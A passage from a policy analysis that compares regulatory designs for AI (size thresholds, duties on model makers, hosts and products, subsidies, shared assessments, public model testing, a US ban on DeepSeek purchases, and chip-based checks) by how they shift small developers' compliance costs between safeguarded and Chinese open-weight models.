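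Revenue is a poor guide to danger, though. A twenty-person company with $100 million from investors and no sales could train a model that is very good at hacking. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* mentions proposals that would instead regulate a company once its total spending on AI research or computing passes a set amount, whatever models it makes. Another option is a capability threshold, which requires someone to test the model. The Future Society estimates that outside testing costs about €101,000, or about a thousandth of the twenty-person company's money. A seven-person firm that fine-tunes someone else's model couldn't afford that, so the test should apply to the original model.

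Any size limit also gives firms a reason to stay under it, as many French firms appear to do at 49 employees. If the letter-drafting rule exempted firms selling up to 150,000 units, a firm at the limit would earn €150,000 with model A. Selling one more unit would trigger the €100,000 bill, so the firm would have to sell 250,000 units to earn as much again. In 2020, France softened its limits by applying many duties only after a firm has exceeded the threshold for five years in a row. An AI law could do the same with a shorter delay, since five years is a long time to leave a fast-growing AI firm unregulated.

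### Making the model's maker supply the evidence

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give information about those models to firms that build on them. Makers that sign the code of practice also promise to answer a customer's reasonable request for more information, normally within 14 days. The maker writes one set of documents for thousands of customers.

Suppose that €60,000 of the start-up's €100,000 bill with model A goes on gathering evidence about the model. If the maker supplies that evidence, the bill drops to €40,000, the cost gap shrinks from €80,000 to €20,000, and the switching point falls from 200,000 units to 50,000. The maker will want to recover the expense, but raising the price per unit by one cent would only move the switching point to about 51,000. In the game that Laufer and colleagues analyse, a rule that binds only the maker of the general-purpose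 model never reduces safety, which is another reason for starting with the maker.

If a foreign developer supplies no evidence, the outcome depends on whether the regulator still requires it from the start-up. If the regulator doesn't, compliance with model B still costs €20,000, and firms selling between 33,000 and 50,000 units still switch from A to B. If it does, the start-up has to commission tests costing perhaps €60,000, which raises its compliance bill with B to €80,000, and no firm leaves A to save on compliance.

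European chemicals law works roughly in the second way. A foreign manufacturer can appoint a representative in the EU to register a substance. If it doesn't, every European importer of a tonne or more a year has to register the substance itself. This gives importers a good reason to buy from manufacturers that have appointed a representative, which in turn gives manufacturers a reason to appoint one.

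The drawback is that firms that never meant to avoid a rule would also bear compliance costs. A hospital supplier may use a Chinese open-weight model because patients' records have to stay on the hospital's own servers, and a start-up can't find out what data a model was trained on if its maker won't disclose it. Regulators can reduce this burden by asking only for evidence that matters to the product. For example, a firm whose assistant can issue refunds should have to show that strangers can't easily hijack it, which it can test without the maker's help, but it shouldn't have to reconstruct the training data.

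### Duties on the product or the host

If a firm's duties depend only on what its product does, switching models doesn't lower its compliance costs. Suppose the letter-drafting software has to pass the same tests whichever model it uses, and the tests cost €20,000 a year. The firm selling 50,000 units earns €30,000 with model A and €10,000 with model B, so it stays with A. Only firms selling fewer than 20,000 units close.

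Most of the EU's high-risk duties have this form. Small firms would probably respond as app developers did to the GDPR, by leaving the market or never entering. This loss grows with the cost of compliance. Legislators can limit it by reserving expensive duties for products that can do serious harm, as the EU has tried to do by listing sensitive uses.

A product rule that is too weak can also backfire if the model's maker leaves the safety work to the seller, as in Laufer and colleagues' game. Combining product duties with duties on the maker avoids this.

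Regulators could instead put the duty on the company that hosts the model. Card payments offer a precedent. Any shop that takes cards has to meet the card industry's security standard, but a shop that leaves the whole transaction to a payment company answers a few dozen questions instead of a few hundred. An AI host could likewise filter and monitor for thousands of small customers. Concordia AI's shutdown test suggests that a provider's filters can make a real difference.

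The duty has to apply to every host, whichever model it runs. If filtering costs two cents per unit on both models, a host still earns 40 cents more per unit with A than with B, so the rule gives no host a reason to switch. According to Lawfare, however, the Trump administration was reportedly weighing an order that would make American companies liable specifically for hosting Chinese models. If that liability added 10 cents per unit to model B, the switching point in the original example would fall only from 200,000 units to 160,000. Some hosts would probably stop offering the models, and their more skilled customers would download the weights and run them without any filter.

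Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models before and after release for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and allowing only those that pass onto the market. Published weights cannot be recalled if they fail a test, so for open-weight models this rule would have to apply to the companies that host them and those that sell products built on them.

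A firm can avoid a duty placed on hosts by running the model on its own machines or renting it from a host abroad. This loophole matters less for the strongest open-weight models, because few small developers own the rack of chips needed to run them. Models that fit on a laptop are easier to self-host, but they are also less dangerous. A firm that uses a foreign host still has to obey the rules for its own product.

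### Sharing the cost

Governments can also pay part of the compliance costs, but the effect depends on the form of the help. The table shows how several kinds of help, and the designs already described, would affect the letter-drafting firms.

| Change | Yearly cost with A | Yearly cost with B | Firms that close (units sold) | Firms that move to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100,000 | €20,000 | Under 33,000 | 33,000 to 200,000 |
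| Maker of A supplies the evidence | €40,000 | €20,000 | Under 33,000 | 33,000 to 50,000 |
| Same, and the regulator demands equal evidence for B | €40,000 | €80,000 | Under 40,000 | None |
| Same product duty for both | €20,000 | €20,000 | Under 20,000 | None |
| Grant of €20,000 to every firm | €80,000 | €0 | None | All under 200,000 |
| Half the bill paid for every firm | €50,000 | €10,000 | Under 17,000 | 17,000 to 100,000 |
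| Compliance service for A at €30,000 | €30,000 | €20,000 | Under 30,000 | None |
| AI does 80 per cent of the work | €20,000 | €4,000 | Under 7,000 | 7,000 to 40,000 |

The grant does worst because it keeps the smallest firms in business on model B, where it covers their whole compliance bill. If the subsidy instead pays half of every firm's bill, fewer firms move to B, but some still do. In general, no firm moves if the compliance cost divided by the margin is no higher for A than for B. With margins of €1.00 for A and €0.60 for B, complying with A can cost up to 1.67 times as much as complying with B. The original ratio is 5, and the same percentage discount on both models doesn't change it. A subsidy therefore has to cut the bill for A, the safeguarded model, by a larger percentage than the bill for B.

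Regulatory sandboxes are the EU's main form of help for firms. A firm develops or tests its product under a regulator's supervision, gets advice on what the law requires, and avoids fines if it follows the agreed plan in good faith. Small firms normally get in free. Britain's financial regulator pioneered the idea in 2016. Economists led by Giulio Cornelli of the Bank for International Settlements found that firms that entered its sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital afterwards than comparable firms that hadn't. This suggests that investors value a regulator's attention, but it doesn't measure compliance costs.

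Sandboxes are too small to change what thousands of firms do. The British regulator accepted 24 of 69 applicants in its first round, and Spain's AI sandbox chose 12 high-risk systems in 2025. The lessons from a sandbox can reach more firms, and in December 2025 Spain's AI supervisor published 16 guides that drew on the sandbox. A plain description of a good technical file could save a firm with no lawyer more money than a place in the sandbox would save a successful applicant.

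Free safety tools make moving to model B less harmful, but they do little to change the cost gap because they work with any model. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models. Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba have all published filter models that anyone can place in front of another model to catch harmful requests and answers. Filters help because a small firm adds most of its risk by using a model without them and with too many permissions. The developer still has to install the tools and decide what to block.

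Firms can also buy compliance as a service. Several companies already sell software that collects the evidence for security audits, and an AI version that cut the compliance cost for model A to €30,000 would end the drift in the example. It would be easiest to build for closed models with standard documents and many users. But a seller has an incentive to make its service quick and easy, so a regulator would have to check a sample of the results.

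### Letting AI do the paperwork

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, by two writers who generally place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, predicts that AI agents will do much of the work of compliance cheaply, including testing models, filing reports, training staff and turning new rules into company procedures. Some work will be hard to automate. An AI agent can't guard a data centre, some tests need people to attack the model, and software can't shorten a six-month waiting period.

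The paper proposes "automatability triggers", under which a legislature passes a safety rule now but the rule takes effect only once AI tools have brought the cost of complying below a set level. Firms would know about the rule in advance, and companies that sell compliance tools could expect demand for them. The paper also suggests that using such tools properly could count as evidence of compliance, and that regulators should automate their own work.

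The idea especially suits small firms, since a firm with no lawyer could buy the same help as a firm with fifty. But it wouldn't by itself stop firms from moving to B. If AI does 80 per cent of the work with either model, the bills fall to €20,000 and €4,000, and firms selling between about 7,000 and 40,000 units still move. A trigger tied to the difference between the two bills would fit this problem better than one tied to the total.

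A rule that takes effect only once compliance costs fall far enough also requires someone to measure those costs. The companies that know them best benefit from a high estimate, which delays the rule. A legislature could instead pay an independent body to take a sample of firms through the requirements every six months and publish the cost. Delay is harder to defend for dangerous models, because AI that can do a firm's compliance work may already be capable of the harm the rule was meant to prevent. A cost trigger therefore looks better suited to rules about hiring tools than to rules about models that can hack.

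### One assessment for several countries

A firm that sells in several countries may have to repeat the same assessment in each. If two countries both have the letter-drafting rule and neither accepts the other's assessment, the cost gap doubles to €160,000, and firms selling fewer than 400,000 units across the two countries prefer model B. If each accepts the other's assessment, the switching point returns to 200,000 units.

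Medical device makers have had a system like this for about a decade. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system. When Canada made the audit compulsory in 2019, small manufacturers objected to the price, and the regulators shortened the audits for small firms. Accepting a shared audit removes duplicate work but doesn't make the first assessment cheap.

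For AI, most of the work is still preparatory. In 2023 Singapore and the American standards agency NIST published a document showing how their voluntary frameworks correspond. This saves firms some reading but doesn't reduce the number of tests they have to run. A company can also hire an auditor to certify that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published the same year, but the certificate doesn't prove compliance with the EU AI Act.

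Mutual recognition helps firms in places that already have similar AI laws, such as Vietnam and the EU. It would do very little for the Nairobi firm with three Dutch customers. Kenya has no AI assessment for the Netherlands to accept, so the firm would have to pay for the whole European one. A developer in a country without such a law would need a cheap certificate from an international body.

Shared assessments are also only as reliable as the weakest assessor. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved the quality system of the French firm PIP for years while PIP was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. Because European countries accept each other's certificates, the implants went on sale across the continent. Regulators usually respond to this risk by inspecting the assessors and keeping the power to withdraw products from their own national markets, and the EU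 AI Act provides for both.

### Public tests and safeguarded open models

Hundreds of small firms build on the same few open-weight models, so it is wasteful for each to test them separately. The Future Society estimated that outside testing of a fairly large model costs about €101,000. If 500 firms use the result, the cost is about €200 per firm. A single firm has little reason to pay the full amount when the other 499 would benefit for free, which is the standard economic argument for the government to pay.

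The American agency CAISI and its British and Japanese counterparts already test some Chinese models and publish the results, mostly about hacking. To help small developers, they would have to test different things and different models. A shop with an AI assistant needs to know how easily a stranger can hijack the model, and it is more likely to use a mid-sized Qwen than Kimi K3. In the earlier example of such a shop, far more firms could switch before the rule did more harm than good if they moved to the model that was harder to hijack. A public ranking that steered firms to that model would therefore do more for safety than a modest change in the cost gap.

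Public tests could slightly increase the move to Chinese models, because they would supply some of the evidence that European firms now struggle to get. But firms that were going to use those models anyway would choose better ones, and because so many firms are switching for price, this benefit probably outweighs the increase. A harder problem is that a test result for the original model doesn't hold after fine-tuning. Firms that alter a model could rerun a short, free version of the test.

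Critics of Chinese models may also not accept test results as decisive. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* combines testing with restrictions aimed specifically at Chinese models. A Chinese developer will reasonably distrust an American test result that could lead to such restrictions. Tests that several countries run together, as Britain and the United States did for Kimi K3, are harder to dismiss, and adding Singapore or Brazil would make them harder still.

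The other half of the idea is to give small developers a safeguarded open-weight model good enough that they don't need a Chinese one. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million over five years to build fully open models. A few weeks later, Swiss universities released Apertus, which has up to 70 billion parameters. Both projects publish their training data or the means to rebuild it, which would resolve the legal-technology firm's complaint that it can't see how open models were trained.

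The funding averages only about $30 million a year, a fraction of what one leading model costs. Public projects can probably match Chinese models for sorting documents or drafting letters, but not for work that needs a very large model. Anyone can also strip the safeguards from a Swiss model. A small developer benefits instead from the documentation, the tests and a maker that answers questions.

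### Restricting foreign models

On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and to remove its products from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the official notice, reports that the order is dated 24 July. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency can request an exception in writing within 60 days if it has a compelling reason, such as a mission that depends on the product.

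The order rests on a 2018 supply-chain law. A council of federal agencies examines a supplier and makes a recommendation. The department then decides for civilian agencies, while defence and intelligence officials decide for their own. The supplier has little recourse after the decision, as Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

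Most of the dangers the department lists come from DeepSeek's own service, which has servers in China, collects personal details when people open an account, and has a phone app with security flaws. A small American firm that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own servers avoids all of these. The only listed danger left is that the model itself may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but the order still bars the firm's product from federal civilian agencies.

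The order also names only one company, so a contractor that drops DeepSeek can replace it with Qwen, which CAISI doesn't seem to have tested. Enforcement will be difficult too. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, notes that DeepSeek is hard to track inside other companies' products. It is hard to tell from outside which model a product uses, and the firm that sells the product may not know which model its supplier uses.

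For a small developer, a procurement ban works like an extra cost of using model B that rises with the developer's sales to the government. In the original example, the firm selling 150,000 units earns €20,000 more with B than with A. Under the ban, using B loses it 60 cents for every unit that federal agencies would have bought, so it returns to A if they would have bought more than about 33,000 units. The firm selling 50,000 units can't return to A, because it would lose €50,000 a year. Losing 17,000 units of federal sales would wipe out its profit with B and force it to close.

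A ban covering private firms would end the drift but would be far harsher. Without model B, firms selling between 100,000 and 200,000 units would go back to model A and make a smaller profit, and those selling between 33,000 and 100,000 would close.

American start-ups made a similar argument in a letter on 22 July. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that a new group, the Little Tech Association, sent it on behalf of nearly 200 companies to the president, the commerce secretary and Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. The group's executive director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI* quotes the letter's central claim, that American leadership needs both "world-leading American open-weight models"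 and continued access to the open models available worldwide.

The founders were mostly worried about cost and competition. Suhail Doshi, who founded the start-up Particle, said that without Chinese models "we're all going to have to spend money on Anthropic". He fairly describes what a ban would do to a firm that chose its model for the price, but this doesn't show that safety rules had pushed anyone to Chinese models. The claim that hundreds of companies would die at once is a guess by people with a stake in the outcome. Many could move to a cheap closed model or to gpt-oss, though they would pay more and lose some quality.

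Larger companies joined in within days. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is a separate industry letter, and Lawfare says Nvidia, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations backed it. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models and Microsoft rents out servers, so neither is neutral. Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on what a model can do and how easily people can misuse it, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*.

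Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes the American approach as a mix of technical defences, limits on government purchasing and support for domestic rivals. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put any maker of Chinese open-weight models on its trade blacklist for allegedly copying American models. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation".

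A ban needn't be airtight to work inside the United States, since most firms obey the law and hosts are easy to find, but it wouldn't reach a developer in Accra or Hanoi. Abroad, the US government promotes packages of American AI technology through an export programme. Applicants must leave Chinese open-weight models out of their packages, and officials may favour bids that draw buyers away from suppliers in countries such as China, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Foreign developers are more likely to respond to an attractive offer than to a ban that doesn't bind them.

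In August 2026 a group of senators wrote that the administration's unpredictable limits on access to American models were increasing the market's incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models (U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). The traffic data so far only weakly support a large effect, but the reasoning is sound. A government that wants firms to stay with closed models should at least publish the conditions under which it might switch them off.

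### Checks built into chips

Gomes instead proposes putting the controls in the chips that run large models, with an international body in charge. This is attractive because large models need special hardware wherever their makers come from and whatever their licences permit. A regulator that can't recall weights might still be able to see where the chips are and, with more advanced designs, what kind of work they are doing.

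Some of the technology exists. Nvidia's data-centre chips can already produce a signed statement that they are genuine and run the expected internal software. A trusted server can also check a chip's location by timing its reply. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip within five milliseconds must be less than 500 kilometres away. Nvidia built optional location software in 2025, after American legislators had proposed making such checks compulsory for exported chips.

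Governments currently control chips by nationality and destination instead. An American rule of 16 November 2026 restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). One country can write such a rule in a few months, but an international body would need the United States, which designs most of the chips, and China, which is building its own, to agree on who may see the data.

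The checks would add little paperwork for small developers, since the chips' owner would handle them. But they would miss most of what small developers do with downloaded models, because small models run on laptops and a chip can't distinguish a start-up's booking assistant from a criminal's phishing tool. The scheme could detect a company secretly training or running a very large model, which is a serious but separate concern.

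Gomes recognizes that detailed chip rules could send users to ungoverned alternatives. Hosts could behave like the start-ups in the original example. If American chips carried costly checks and Chinese ones didn't, some hosts would buy Chinese chips, and their customers would unknowingly use them too. An international body could prevent this only if the makers of both kinds of chip joined. Poorer countries would also need seats on it and access to computing in return for accepting inspection. Without these, they would have good reason to see the body as another way for rich countries to decide who gets AI.

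### The designs compared

The cost-gap ratings follow from the worked examples, but the safety ratings are judgements because no government has yet measured how any of these designs affects the models that small developers use.

| Design | Does it shrink the cost gap? | Does it keep the safety gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small firms by revenue | Yes, to zero, with a jump at the limit | Lost at small firms, kept at large ones |
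| Regulate only large or highly capable model makers | Yes, small developers have no duty | Mostly, if someone tests well-funded newcomers |
| Maker supplies the evidence | Yes, and fully if the regulator wants equal evidence for foreign models | Yes |
| Same duties for the product whatever the model | Yes, to zero, though some small firms close | Yes, if model makers also have duties |
| Duties on every host | It adds no gap | Yes, except for firms that run the model themselves |
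| Flat grants | No, and more firms survive on the foreign model | Partly |
| Sandboxes and compliance services | Yes, if they cut costs most for safeguarded models, but sandboxes are tiny | Yes, with spot checks |
| Automatability triggers | Partly | Delayed until the tools are ready |
| One assessment for several countries | Yes, for exporters whose home country has a similar law | Yes, if every assessor is strict |
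| Public tests of open-weight models | Little | Yes, by steering firms to safer models |
| Publicly funded open models | Little, but they offer a documented alternative | Yes, where the model is good enough |
| Ban on federal purchases of DeepSeek | Only for firms that sell to the government | Little, since firms can move to other untested models |
| Ban on all foreign open-weight models | It removes the option and closes some firms | Partly, and only inside the country |
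| Checks built into chips | No | For very large models only, if China takes part |
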